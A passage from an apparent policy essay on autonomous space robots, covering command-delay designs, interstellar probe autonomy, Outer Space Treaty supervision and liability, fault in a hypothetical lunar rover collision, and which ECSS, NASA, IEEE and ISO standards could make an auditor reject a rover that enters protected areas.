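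Giving the robot a narrow power to delay commands would avoid most of this danger. Each command could carry the number of the last log entry the operators had read. If they had read up to entry 412, and entry 415 reported a possible sign of life, the robot would hold a drilling command and send back entry 415. Once the operators had read it, they could repeat the command with the new number, and the robot would obey. The software would only have to compare two numbers and check whether the command was on a list of actions that could do lasting harm. At Mars, the delay would be at least one signal round trip, often plus a wait for the next contact.

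The robot should never hold back a command to stop, enter safe mode or switch off the software that holds commands back. An ordinary repeated command should not override a hard constraint. That would require the people responsible for the constraint to approve a change to it.

### A probe whose questions take years to answer

All of this assumes contact will return soon enough to matter. A probe at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would be more than four light-years away, so an answer to any question would take nearly nine years to arrive. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) notes that a spacecraft on such a journey would have to act autonomously. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) observes that today's probes essentially wait for orders when they meet something new, which would not be an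 option so far from Earth.

Hein and Baxter describe four types of probe. An Explorer carries out a science programme that people defined before launch. A Philosopher devises its own programme, forms hypotheses and tests them, "within philosophical parameters such as planetary protection". A Founder builds habitats for people and might alter a whole planet. An Ambassador handles first contact with an alien civilization while obeying a Prime Directive, *Star Trek*'s name for a rule against interfering with other societies.

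Stopping to ask would ruin most of these missions. A probe that spent 30 years at its destination could ask three questions in sequence, and its orbit might decay or its equipment fail while it waited. Continuing under the last approval would suit an Explorer as long as the new star system resembled what its designers expected. Hein and Baxter argue that an Explorer's ability to achieve its goals would fall towards zero as its surroundings became less like the Solar System. They assume this rather than demonstrate it, and they have narrow, pre-trained software in mind, so a more general AI might do better. Even so, the probe would be most likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings, where it would also most need advice.

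The candidate rule is also hard to apply at this distance. If standing authority expired in less than nine years, a probe that asked for renewal on arrival would not get an answer in time. If authority lasted for decades, the expiry date would offer little protection. Designers could replace the date with a limit on actions or a condition. For example, they could permit two landings, and only after a ten-year survey from orbit had found no sign of life. News from Earth would be more than four years old when it arrived, so the probe could rely only on facts it could check itself.

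Designers would have to rely more on prohibitions, which would also be harder to write. Hein and Baxter point out that a probe able to manufacture parts can take actions that it could not take at launch. A list of forbidden actions would soon have gaps. A ban on outcomes, such as "No object from Earth may touch a surface that could support life", would also cover tools that the probe invented later, but only if its software could recognize such a surface. A Philosopher could also build copies of itself to explore other stars, so designers would need to ensure that every copy kept the same limits and cap the number of copies.

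A Founder's mission is to build a habitat, and construction could destroy whatever already lived there. If the probe found microbes after 50 years of travel, the news would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a command to stop would take just as long to get back. The construction might be finished by then. Unless the software made building conditional on a search for life, the people who approved the launch would in effect have approved the construction too.

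## State supervision and liability for an autonomous robot

A state remains answerable for a robot even when nobody can reach it. Three articles of the Outer Space Treaty determine which state is answerable, and none makes an exception for machines that choose their own actions. The treaty wording below comes from the official text in the treaty collection of the United Nations (2002).

| Article | Operative words | State concerned |
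|---|---|---|
| VI | "international responsibility for national activities"; "authorization and continuing supervision" | The state whose agency or company runs the robot |
| VII | "internationally liable for damage" | Any state that launches the robot, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it |
| VIII | "retain jurisdiction and control" | The state that has the robot on its registry |

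One robot can involve several states, since a company might register in one country, run its control room in another and buy its launch in a third. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* accepts that, on a broad reading of Article VI, more than one state can be responsible for the same private activity.

"Control" in Article VIII more naturally means legal authority than a working radio link, so the registry state's law applies to the robot wherever it goes. If control required a working link, the United States would have lost its rights over MAVEN when it lost contact with the orbiter.

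### How far a state answers for a company

Lawyers disagree about what Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does when a company's robot breaks the treaty. *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) compares the two main positions. Bin Cheng, whose view most scholars accept, held that the company's breach counts as the state's own, as if a government agency had operated the robot. Article VI makes states responsible for national activities "and for assuring" that these conform to the treaty. Cheng argued that responsibility for national activities must therefore add something to the duty to assure. He also pointed out that Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states in space, and the United States, which wanted companies there too.

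Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, argues that the ordinary rules of international law still apply. Under those rules, a company's act counts as the state's only if there is a particular link between them, such as the state directing the act. He thinks a treaty of basic principles is unlikely to depart dramatically from general law, and finds little discussion of the sentence in the negotiating record.

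Stotler finds both arguments compelling. States have mostly behaved as if Cheng were right, while Schmeichel's reading follows the standard rules for interpreting treaties more closely. On Cheng's view, a state could supervise an autonomous rover perfectly and still be responsible for a breach, whereas on Schmeichel's it would usually be at fault only for its own failure to authorise or supervise properly.

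### A private rover behind the Sun

Suppose a two-week solar conjunction prevents a company and the state that licensed it from sending commands to the company's rover on Mars. Whether the state is still providing "continuing supervision" depends on what that phrase requires.

Under an intervention reading, the state must be able to step in, at least by ordering the company to stop the rover. The word "continuing" has to add something to "authorization", and an official who can only learn of the damage afterwards is not supervising in the usual sense. Martin and Freeland, space lawyers who have written often on AI, lean towards this reading. They expect people will have to intervene beyond the initial programming, but they do not say how quickly.

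Under a strict intervention reading, the state would break the treaty at every solar conjunction, even if the rover stayed parked. It would arguably break it on ordinary days too, since a command to stop takes minutes to arrive. Companies could then never lawfully operate on Mars, while NASA could, because the sentence on supervision covers only "non-governmental entities". The drafters are unlikely to have meant this. They knew about distant spacecraft, since NASA's Mariner 4 had flown past Mars in 1965, and they wrote the article for the Moon "and other celestial bodies".

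On a licensing reading, the state supervises the operator through licences, reports and approval of the design. The treaty's text gives this some support, because the state must supervise the company's activities, and the company is on Earth, where officials can contact it throughout the blackout. Ground Based Space Matters' *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies* (2016) argues that the treaty leaves each country to decide how to comply with its "rather ambiguous terms". In practice, the regulator would approve the rover's limits before launch, receive its map and stored commands before the conjunction, and read the logs afterwards. On this reading, the state would comply throughout, even though nobody could intervene for fourteen days.

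Supervision can become mere paperwork. A state might approve a design in 2028, file the annual reports, and still claim to be supervising in 2035, after the company has replaced most of the software. Moriba Jah, who studies the tracking of objects in orbit, wants a stricter standard. In *Authorization of Space Activities*, by Aoki, Jah and Hobe, he takes supervision to mean "oversight and critical watching" of every activity, and says that no government manages it. He would refuse authorisation to any operator that does not supply the data a state needs.

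Jah asks for information, which is easier to provide than a way to stop the rover. Spacecraft at Mars can still report their health on most days of a conjunction, so a regulator with access to such data could monitor a private rover for most of that time.

Suppose that on day five the rover drives into a possible habitat because its map was wrong, and that this counts as harmful contamination under Article IX. The two disputes about Article VI then combine as follows.

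| | Supervision means power to intervene | Supervision means licences, reports and design approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheng:** the company's breach is the state's | The state failed to supervise, and also answers for the contamination | The state may have supervised properly, but still answers for the contamination |
| **Schmeichel:** ordinary rules apply | The state failed to supervise, but the contamination is not normally its own act | The state did wrong only if its licence or checks were inadequate |

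The licensing reading is better, provided that the approval covers the communications blackout and any later change to the software. Before contact ends, the regulator should know what the rover may do alone, who gave it permission, and when that permission expires. AstroForge's Autonomy-1, the mission designed to run without commands from the ground, would not satisfy the intervention reading if operators had no way to command it. It could satisfy the licensing reading only if a regulator had examined the limits on its control system.

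Some states may lack the legal power to supervise private space operators. Hobe counts about 25 countries with national space laws, and their licence conditions differ. Ground Based Space Matters holds that American companies may operate in space without authorisation, because the Outer Space Treaty binds only the country until Congress legislates. Even if this is correct, it would not relieve the United States of international responsibility. Aoki writes that a state is responsible for a private operator's wrongful act regardless of its national law.

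### Absolute liability and fault

Responsibility under Article VI concerns breaches of the law, while liability under Article VII concerns damage, which can happen without any breach. The 1972 Liability Convention details this liability, with one rule for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight and another for damage anywhere else.

For damage on Earth or to aircraft, the launching state is "absolutely liable". The claimant has to show that the space object caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. This protects people on the ground, who took no part in the flight and could do nothing to avoid the damage. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and accepted three million. A launching state can reduce what it owes by proving that the claimant's side was grossly negligent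 or intended to cause damage.

Autonomous software makes little difference to a launching state's liability for damage on the ground. If the software steered a capsule carrying samples from Mars into a house, the state would have to pay even if its engineers had made no mistakes. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, quotes the view of Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021), in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, that absolute liability raises no particular difficulty for autonomous objects. Li would still reconsider absolute liability, because a state with less control over a machine is less able to prevent an accident. But the state still controls whether the machine flies, and absolute liability gives it a reason to make that decision carefully.

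For damage elsewhere, a launching state is liable only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. Both sides have chosen to take part in a risky activity, so neither needs the protection owed to a bystander. The Convention does not define fault. According to Li, the drafters deliberately left out a standard of care because they thought collisions in space were unlikely and did not want to delay the treaty. *State liability for space object collisions* (Dennerley, 2018) proposes filling this gap by drawing on general international law.

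### A collision on the Moon

Suppose State B has parked a rover with its solar panel unfolded on a sunlit ridge near the Moon's south pole. A company licensed by State A operates a second rover nearby, which chooses its own route along the ridge. The second rover breaks the panel because its camera software misclassified the panel, seen edge-on, as a shadow.

Much of B's claim is simple. A rover is a space object, the panel is property, and B knows whose rover hit it, while victims of orbital debris often do not know whose object hit them. The rover's software does not complicate this. Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, treats the software as a component of the space object and looks for fault in the people and companies behind the rover, for whom the state is responsible. The rover itself cannot be legally at fault.

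What those people did wrong depends on facts that the collision alone does not reveal:

- **An old map.** B had published its rover's position a month earlier, and the company never loaded it. This is ordinary carelessness.
- **A gap in testing.** The company tested its detector on thousands of pictures, but none with the Sun near the horizon. At the lunar pole the Sun is always near the horizon, so a competent team should have noticed.
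- **A remaining error.** The company tested thoroughly, measured a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, took sensible precautions, and was unlucky. There is probably no fault, and B bears the loss.

Chatzipanagiotis lists other factors to consider when deciding fault, including software updates, warnings to users and the possibility of human intervention. He also suggests a minimum standard, under which there is fault if a reasonable human operating a conventional machine would most likely have avoided the damage. This comparison is realistic on the Moon because a person could have driven the rover from Earth.

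Suppose human drivers miss 1 obstacle in 100 and the software misses 1 in 1,000, but not the same ones. The software will sometimes hit something that any person would have seen. Judging it on each mistake separately would penalise the company for choosing the safer option. A court would judge a human driver on the single mistake, but here the relevant fault is that of the people who decided to use the software, and the overall error rate is a better test of their decision.

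B must also show that the fault caused the damage. Chatzipanagiotis worries that a system that learns and decides for itself may act in ways nobody could foresee, which would break the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the broken panel. This seems too generous to the company, because a team that has measured its detector's miss rate knows the detector will sometimes miss, even though nobody could have predicted the exact route.

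### A published standard as the measure of care

Because fault is not defined, B has to show what a careful operator would have done. Chatzipanagiotis would look to agreements between the states, national laws, non-binding codes, technical standards and industry practice. A technical standard can serve as evidence of due care even when it does not bind the operator.

Suppose a published standard called for lunar operators to keep a margin between a rover and other people's equipment equal to three standard deviations of position error plus the stopping distance. With a standard deviation of 8 m and a stopping distance of 1 m, as in the earlier keep-out example, the margin is 25 m. According to the log, A's company used only two standard deviations plus the stopping distance, or 17 m, and the rover was 18 m closer to B's panel than it had calculated.

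The standard then helps to decide both fault and causation. The company fell short of published good practice, and with the full 25 m margin the same error would have left 7 m to spare. If the error had been 26 m, the rover could have hit the panel even with the full margin, so the shortfall would not have caused the damage. If the company had kept to the full margin, it could cite the standard in its defence.

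Compliance with a standard should not settle the matter. An industry committee might agree on a margin because it was cheap, and Chatzipanagiotis warns that competition can lead to poor safety practice. A company that knew its rover's position error had doubled could not reasonably rely on the old margin. States A and B might also have followed different standards. A standard that both had helped to write, or that A had put into the company's licence, would carry more weight than one from B's industry.

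The standard would be of little use without the log, which the company holds and the Convention does not require it to hand over. B must normally present its claim through diplomatic channels within a year. If a further year of negotiation fails, either state can ask for a three-member Claims Commission. The commission sets its own procedure, so it could ask for the log, but its decision is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound. Hertzfeld (2010) argues that fault liability for accidents in space will rarely, if ever, lead to compensation. A standard that required operators to keep a log and share it after a collision might help B more than a precise margin would.

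Shared launches can make the claim harder still. If A's rover had been launched from B's territory, B would be a launching state of the rover that hit it. States that jointly launch an object are each liable for all the damage it causes, and can then claim from one another. Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*, expect states to resist paying for a badly designed AI system that another launching state procured.

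### Whether robots need different rules

In *The Normative Challenges of AI in Outer Space*, Pagallo, Bassi and Durante (2023) think the treaties are increasingly inadequate for AI. They expect some standards for machines in space to be stricter than on Earth, some softer and some entirely new. When in doubt, they favour a "principle of equality", which holds robots and humans to the same standard. Their example is a traveller who develops peritonitis, a dangerous abdominal infection, far from Earth with only a robot surgeon aboard. Requiring the robot to outperform a human doctor could mean letting the patient die, so they would require only the same diligence and success rate. This fits the argument for judging A's detector by its overall record. The principle is less helpful for tasks with no human comparison, such as recognising Martian life.

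Pagallo and colleagues also draw on proposals by a European Union expert group. One would reverse the burden of proof when an operator fails to log information, so A would have to disprove fault if the company had kept no log. Another would set up compensation funds for victims who cannot recover their losses from anyone. Of all these ideas, the reversed burden fits the lunar case best, because it holds the only party that could have recorded the evidence responsible when it is missing.

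Martin and Freeland hold that Articles VI to VIII already apply to AI, but doubt that fault-based liability will suit every accident involving a robot. They want any future rules to depend partly on the degree of automation. In a 2021 article, Freeland and Martin expect the programmer to remain responsible in most circumstances, if anyone can identify that person, and regard the opacity of AI decisions as the crucial point. Opacity matters less in the lunar case than this suggests, because B does not need to know why the network detected a shadow if it can show that nobody tested the network in low sunlight.

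The Space Generation Advisory Council, an organisation for students and young professionals in the space sector, has taken no position on fault. Its paper *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*, by Tricco, Almenar and colleagues, raises the questions of whether the software developer's state might be at fault and whether an AI system should have legal personality. It then sets them aside to discuss data sharing, cybersecurity, military uses and intellectual property. Data sharing and cybersecurity still bear on the collision, because the company's conduct would look quite different if B had refused to share its rover's position or an intruder had altered the company's map.

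### The argument that the treaties suffice

A sceptic could reply that none of this calls for new law. Launching states answer for their space objects whatever software runs them, so they cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a neural network, just as they have never been able to by blaming a valve. Chatzipanagiotis supports the central premise, finding that AI does not change whose conduct counts as the state's.

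The sceptic is right that a state can be held responsible without making robots legal persons, and the existing rule is enough for damage on Earth. On the Moon, knowing which state is responsible does not settle what its company should have done. That gap has existed since the Convention was adopted and would exist even if a person had been steering. A technical standard could fill much of it without changing the treaties, so the sceptic's argument is stronger against a new treaty than against a standard.

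The treaties offer the least protection against harm to things that nobody owns. The Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of property. This covers a broken solar panel, but not a contaminated habitat on Mars or wheel tracks across the first footprints on the Moon. Another state could argue that the contamination broke Article IX and that the licensing state is responsible under Article VI, but it would have no property loss to claim for. For most of the things that ethical constraints protect, the threat of a compensation claim therefore gives a company little reason to be careful. States have to rely mainly on the conditions they write into the licence before launch.

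## What technical standards already require

A regulator who writes licence conditions for a rover can cite a technical standard instead of inventing engineering requirements. This helps only if the standard contains a requirement that a bad rover would fail. Suppose an auditor, meaning anyone independent of the project who checks evidence against a document, finds in a simulation that a rover would enter a forbidden area while out of contact with Earth. To be useful in this case, the standard must give the auditor grounds to reject the rover.

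### Process, performance and design

A standard can prescribe how a team works, what the finished robot must achieve, or how the team must build it. The table uses invented wording to show one ethical constraint, protecting a possible habitat on Mars, in each form.

| Form | Example | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The team shall draw keep-out zones with a planetary protection specialist and record every doubtful place it left out | Maps, minutes and signatures |
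| Performance | The chance that the rover enters a keep-out zone during its mission, blackouts included, shall be at most 1 in 10,000 | Test results and calculations |
| Design | A monitor separate from the planner shall stop the wheels within 25 m of a zone | Code and hardware |

An auditor can check a process before the rover exists, but learns little about how the rover will drive. A performance limit applies directly to the driving and leaves engineers free to choose a method. It is hard to prove by testing alone, since showing with 95% confidence that the chance of an entry is at most 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 simulated missions without one. The design rule is the easiest to inspect, but a rover with the right monitor would pass even if its map were blank.

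In the European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which each project either turns into a requirement or drops. An auditor can reject a rover only for violating a requirement written with "shall".

### Cleanliness rules and where a rover drives

The European planetary protection standard, ECSS (2019), comes closest to giving the auditor grounds for rejection. It requires a mission that reaches a Mars special region by roving or drilling to meet the strict spore limits described earlier, either for the whole lander or for the parts that touch the region. An ordinary rover that drove into a special region in the simulation would break this requirement.

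But the requirement concerns cleanliness, so a sterile rover could enter any number of times. The auditor would also have to supply the simulation, because under the requirements for Mars surface missions the supplier doesn't have to show where the rover might drive by mistake, or estimate how likely a software fault is to send it into a gully. The standard is stricter about collisions with a protected world. Engineers who calculate the probability of a collision must include "hardware, software and operational reliability", so they have to estimate how likely a software fault is to crash an orbiter into Mars.

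Another clause covers abnormal conditions that could cause "a high probability of inadvertent biological contamination" of a special region. Its example is a hard landing, but an auditor might argue that a navigation fault qualifies too. If that argument succeeded, the team would have to make the rover cleaner but would not have to improve how it drives.

The standard is more useful for drawing the map. It lists features that teams must treat as special regions until someone shows otherwise, including certain gullies, underground cavities, and everything more than 5 m below the surface. Slope streaks are on the list if repeated images show them growing in stages or returning in later years. Streaks that only look similar are "candidates", which specialists judge case by case. The streaks near Curiosity, which faded and did not return, would probably be candidates. Teams must also update their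 assessment during the mission when new evidence puts a special region within the rover's reach, but the standard doesn't require them to send the result to the rover.

Under this standard, a planetary protection approval authority approves each project's requirements and runs its own tests on flight hardware. The 156-page *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026) uses the Rosalind Franklin rover's landing site as an example in its section on special regions, but none of its main headings concerns driving or onboard software.

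The 2019 edition of ECSS's planetary protection standard builds on COSPAR's 2017 policy, but it was still the active edition in ECSS's *Space sustainability* list, which carries a notice from June 2026. European practice has spread beyond ESA. The British government's *Technical framework for implementing planetary protection requirements* relies on the ECSS document, and the Japanese space agency JAXA's *Planetary Protection Program Standard* (2024) is a translation of an ESA standard.

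### Forbidden transitions and the ground's override

ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) requires European spacecraft to be able to keep working for days without support from the ground. The same document would be a natural place to list what they must not do during that time. It does contain one general prohibition, requiring the spacecraft to block "forbidden mode transitions" on board.

A mode is an operating state, not a place. But a transition between modes also counts as forbidden when its preconditions are not met, so a project could define drilling as a mode and site approval as a precondition for entering it. A rover that began drilling at an unapproved site would then violate a mandatory requirement, whether or not it was in contact with operators. Driving is harder to restrict this way because crossing a line on a map doesn't normally change a rover's mode.

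The next clause weakens the prohibition by requiring that ground operators be able to force any forbidden transition. ECSS intends this for exceptional cases, such as shutting a spacecraft down permanently. Ground operators must also be able to switch off each autonomous function, and in normal modes a function stays off until they switch it on again. Operators might disable a keep-out monitor on the last day before a solar conjunction to free a rover that has stopped unnecessarily, then forget to re-enable it. The rover would spend two weeks without the monitor while still complying with the standard.

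An override makes sense for engineering faults because a false alarm could otherwise end a mission. The standard already lists checking each command's authorization as a possible security measure, so a mission could issue a separate key that lets only its planetary protection officer override an ethical constraint.

Other clauses would help the auditor a little. Autonomous functions may use only valid data, which excludes outdated readings from equipment that is switched off. The software that detects failures must also be independent of the software that normally controls the spacecraft. However, a function is "mission-critical" only if it could permanently degrade the mission by running wrongly or at the wrong time. That definition might not cover drilling into a habitat, which could be the mission's greatest success. The document's requirements extend beyond the mission mainly at the end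 of a spacecraft's life, when operators must be able to leave it in a state that is "safe for the space environment".

### The machine learning handbook and the standard to follow it

The ECSS machine learning handbook, the source of the safety cage, offers only guidance and sets no binding requirements. It advises teams to apply the ordinary software standards as far as they can. The main one, ECSS's *Software* (2025), covers the work from defining requirements to maintaining the software.

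The handbook excludes the most critical software, known as Category A. Whether a rover's planner belongs there depends on how people classify the harm it could do:

1. Category A software could cause a catastrophe if it failed, and nothing else would compensate.
2. Catastrophes include deaths and also "severe detrimental environmental effects".
3. If contaminating a Martian habitat is such an effect, a learned planner that alone decided whether to enter would be in Category A, outside the handbook's scope.
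4. If engineers added a safety cage written as conventional Category A software, the planner could drop to Category B, which the handbook covers.

The existing categories would therefore favour a separate check if somebody had settled the third step. ECSS has settled it for contamination of Earth, where its planetary protection standard classifies the release of unsterilized Martian material as catastrophic. According to a note in the standard, nobody expects a catastrophe, and the classification is a precaution because so much is unknown. The requirements for Mars surface missions contain no equivalent classification for Earth organisms released on Mars. Adding one would connect the contamination rules to the software rules without any new engineering method.

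A future standard would also need a stricter threshold than the handbook's rule of thumb for classifiers, which treats an F1 score above 0.9 as very good. The F1 score combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that achieved 90% on both would have an F1 score of 0.9 and would miss about 20 of 200 forbidden sites. The handbook warns, however, that the acceptable score depends heavily on how critical the application is.

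ECSS's planned binding counterpart, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on engineering and verifying machine learning software, still seems to be in preparation. A chart from ECSS (2025) marks it as in production or planned, and it does not appear in ECSS's *Space engineering* list, which has a June 2026 notice. In March 2026, Federico Chiusano, ESA's head of space standardisation, listed machine learning among the active working groups in a talk included in the workshop slides that open with Domenjoud's *Welcome Words* (2026). An ESA project with KP Labs and Airbus is developing verification methods that could contribute to an industry-wide standard. Its three test cases are finding anomalies in satellite data, observing Earth and navigating by camera, which is the closest of the three to a rover's work.

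ECSS is restructuring its whole collection of standards to separate requirements from ways of meeting them and from background information, and expects to publish the new issue by the end of 2026. It considers some of its standards a possible basis for process audits but plans no certification scheme. Chiusano counts more than 30,000 ECSS requirements, including 80 in the sustainability branch, which covers debris and planetary protection.

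### NASA's hazards

NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D (2022), bind NASA's own projects. Several of the rules for safety-critical software would suit a keep-out zone. The software must check prerequisites before carrying out a safety-critical command, and no single software event may set off an identified hazard. It must also respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazardous event. Beyond the Moon, the software would in practice have to respond on board because of signal delay, even when in contact with Earth.

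These requirements apply only to what the project has listed as a hazard. If the list includes entry into a forbidden area, the auditor can reject the rover for lacking a prerequisite check or for reacting too slowly. The same rover would pass if the list included only hazards such as battery fires and lost antennas.

NASA has its own planetary protection documents. NPR 8715.24 (2021) sets the procedure for robotic missions, and the technical standard NASA-STD-8719.27 (2022) gives the details. Like the European standard, they deal mainly with cleanliness, trajectories and documentation. They could justify rejecting a rover too dirty for the area it would enter, but they don't set a test for its navigation software. Isaacman's directive of September 2026 put all these requirements under review, so an auditor would need to check which version a mission had agreed to.

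### ISO's space committees and CCSDS

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two committees for space, one for spacecraft and their operation and the other for space data. ISO 24113, from the first committee, shows that a space standard can protect a shared environment. It limits the debris that missions leave in orbit, and the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) has adopted it.

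ISO's work on operability is closer to the rover's situation but doesn't answer the audit question. ISO 14950, published in 2004 and adopted in India by BIS (2024), treats operability as the quality that lets a ground team run a spacecraft throughout its life with few resources. The draft ISO/DIS 23041 has a section on autonomy levels in its annex on uncrewed spacecraft, but those levels alone don't limit where a rover may go.

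The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), an organisation of space agencies, standardises the formats for transmitting commands and measurements. One of its protocols lets a spacecraft check that a command came from its operators, but an authentic, correctly formatted command can still send a rover into a habitat. CCSDS could help missions share constraints by defining a common format for keep-out zones. Operators could then send each zone, along with the short record suggested earlier, to any agency's rover.

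### Ethics standards that leave out space

The standards that deal most directly with ethics come from outside the space sector. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7000 in 2021. It describes how a team can consult the people a system affects, rank the relevant values and turn them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted it in 2022. A rover team could follow it today, and an auditor could check whether the team had skipped a step. But the standard leaves the choice of values to the team, so it does not forbid any particular behaviour.

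IEEE 7001 (2021) defines measurable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for groups such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Alan Winfield, whose group built the consequence engine, helped lead the drafting and described the proposed scheme with his co-authors in 2021. One level for users requires a system to answer questions such as "What would you do if…?" Before a blackout, operators could ask a rover what it would do if its only route to a rock crossed a keep-out zone. The auditor could fail the rover for not answering, but not for truthfully answering that it would drive across.

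IEEE 7007 (2021), the standard on ethically driven robots, formally defines concepts such as norms and ethical violations, and the relations between them. Two agencies could use it to define "violation" the same way, but they would still have to agree on which actions count as violations.

IEEE 7009 (2024) covers fail-safe mechanisms, which limit the harm when an autonomous system fails. Loss of contact is an obvious case to analyse with it. However, a planner may enter a forbidden area while everything works as intended, and no fail-safe mechanism would start unless the team had defined the entry itself as a failure.

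The British Standards Institution's BS 8611, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, applies ordinary risk assessment to ethical hazards. The first edition defined ethical harm to include damage to environmental well-being, which on a generous reading might cover the Martian environment. Because the standard is a guide, an auditor could recommend it but could not fail a rover for departing from it.

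### AI management and functional safety

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and independent certifiers can audit against it. The organisation must assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, but it could complete this assessment without considering microbes. A certificate would show that a company had a procedure for considering harm, but not how its rover would drive.

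Functional safety concerns equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as an automatic brake. The 2010 edition of the general standard, IEC 61508, counts environmental damage as harm and sets measurable targets. At the third of its four levels, a safety function that is needed no more than once a year may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 cases. If a rover's planner proposed a forbidden route once a year for ten years, a monitor that failed at that limit would have about a 1% chance of letting at least one through.

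An auditor could use this figure to reject a weak monitor, but only if the project had declared entry a hazard and assigned the monitor a safety integrity level. IEC 61508 also predates modern learned planners. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses ways of using AI in or around safety functions but sets no requirements.

### Which documents could stop the rover

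The audit answers assume that the project has adopted the document without removing the relevant clauses.

| Document | Status | Scope | Force | Could an auditor reject the rover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS planetary protection | 2019 edition active | Contamination | By contract | Yes, if the area is a special region and the rover is not clean enough |
| ECSS operability | Revised 2025 | Uncrewed spacecraft | By contract | Only if the project makes the action a forbidden mode transition |
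| ECSS software | Revised 2025 | Software engineering | By contract | Only if the project has written its own requirement |
| ECSS machine learning handbook | Published 2024 | Learned components, except Category A | Guidance | No |
| ECSS-E-ST-40-02C | In preparation | Machine learning software | None yet | Not yet |
| NASA NPR 7150.2D | 2022 edition | NASA software | NASA projects | Only if entry is a listed hazard |
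| NASA planetary protection documents | 2021 and 2022; under review | Contamination by robotic missions | NASA projects | Only for insufficient cleanliness |
| ISO 14950 | Published 2004 | Spacecraft operability | Voluntary | No |
| CCSDS data standards | Various | Commands and data | Voluntary until adopted | No |
| IEEE 7000 | Published 2021 | Values in design | Voluntary | Only for a skipped step |
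| IEEE 7001 | Published 2021 | Transparency | Voluntary | Only for poor explanations |
| IEEE 7007 | Published 2021 | Ethical concepts for robots | Voluntary | No |
| IEEE 7009 | Published 2024 | Fail-safe design | Voluntary | Only if entry counts as a failure |
| BS 8611 | Revised 2023 | Ethical hazards of robots | Guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Organisations that use AI | Voluntary; certifiable | No |
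| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition | Safety functions | Voluntary until adopted | Only if entry is a declared hazard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | AI and functional safety | Information | No |

A standard for this subject would have to cover ethics, space and control software together. The planetary protection documents protect something of moral importance in space but barely cover control software. The ECSS operability standard and NASA's software rules cover the software but leave each project to decide whether harm to another world matters. The IEEE and British documents cover ethics in machines and would apply to a rover only because their scope is so broad.

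NASA's *Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closest to combining all three. It applies principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability to AI throughout the agency, but it gives teams questions to consider instead of requirements, so a rover can't be tested for compliance with it. No published international standard appears to set ethical constraints for the software of exploration robots.

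### Can a badly behaved robot pass?

Critics of process standards could object that a team can follow IEEE 7000 faithfully and still build a rover that drives straight across damp ground. The team could consult scientists, engineers and investors, rank an early discovery above the protection of microbes, and record its reasons. The criticism is correct. Stricter paperwork wouldn't answer it, because an auditor would find every document in order and the team would have done what the standard requires.

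The records still have some value because a regulator who reads the ranking before launch can refuse the licence. Refusing it would be much harder if the priority existed only as a number in the planner.

Defenders of process standards reply that a fixed list of prohibitions would soon be out of date. The 2019 planetary protection standard gives them some support, because COSPAR has since rewritten its test for icy worlds. But the temperature and water-activity limits for Martian special regions are the same in the standard and COSPAR's 2026 policy. ECSS also avoids part of the problem by having the approval authority supply the latest mission categories, which can then change without a revision to the standard.

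A behavioural rule could work the same way. For example, a standard might require that a rover "shall not enter any area marked forbidden on the latest approved map, with or without contact". If scientists changed their minds about a streak, only the map would need revising. A process standard could govern how people draw the map and who approves it, and a performance limit could specify how often the rover may fail.

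An auditor could test such a rule in a simulator by drawing an invented forbidden area across the shortest route to a rock, cutting the link to Earth, and ordering the rover to reach the rock. Later runs could add a growing position error, a slipping wheel, or a monitor that the operators had switched off before the blackout. A rover that entered the area more often than the limit allowed would fail, regardless of its paperwork. The auditor should choose the areas and keep them secret until the test, because a team that knew them in advance could tune the software to avoid only those areas.

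## Who could set a common standard and make it binding

A rule such as "do not enter any area marked forbidden on the latest approved map" needs someone to publish it and someone to make operators follow it. States could negotiate it at the United Nations, scientists could recommend it, engineers could write it into a technical standard, partners in a lunar programme could agree on it, or the European Union could make it law. These routes differ in legitimacy, technical skill, speed, reach over the main space powers, and consequences for an operator who breaks the rule.

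### COPUOS and consensus

COPUOS, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, has the best claim to represent all countries. It dates from 1958, negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, and had 110 member states in 2026, including the United States, China and Russia. It decides everything by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) argues that the growing membership gives the committee more legitimacy, but that members also have to weaken its texts before everyone will accept them.

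The work is slow. The voluntary guidelines on long-term sustainability took from 2010 to 2019. A working group on space resources, such as lunar ice, started in 2021. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026), the group plans up to six extra meetings, starting in September 2026, to reach consensus by 2027 on a first set of recommended principles.

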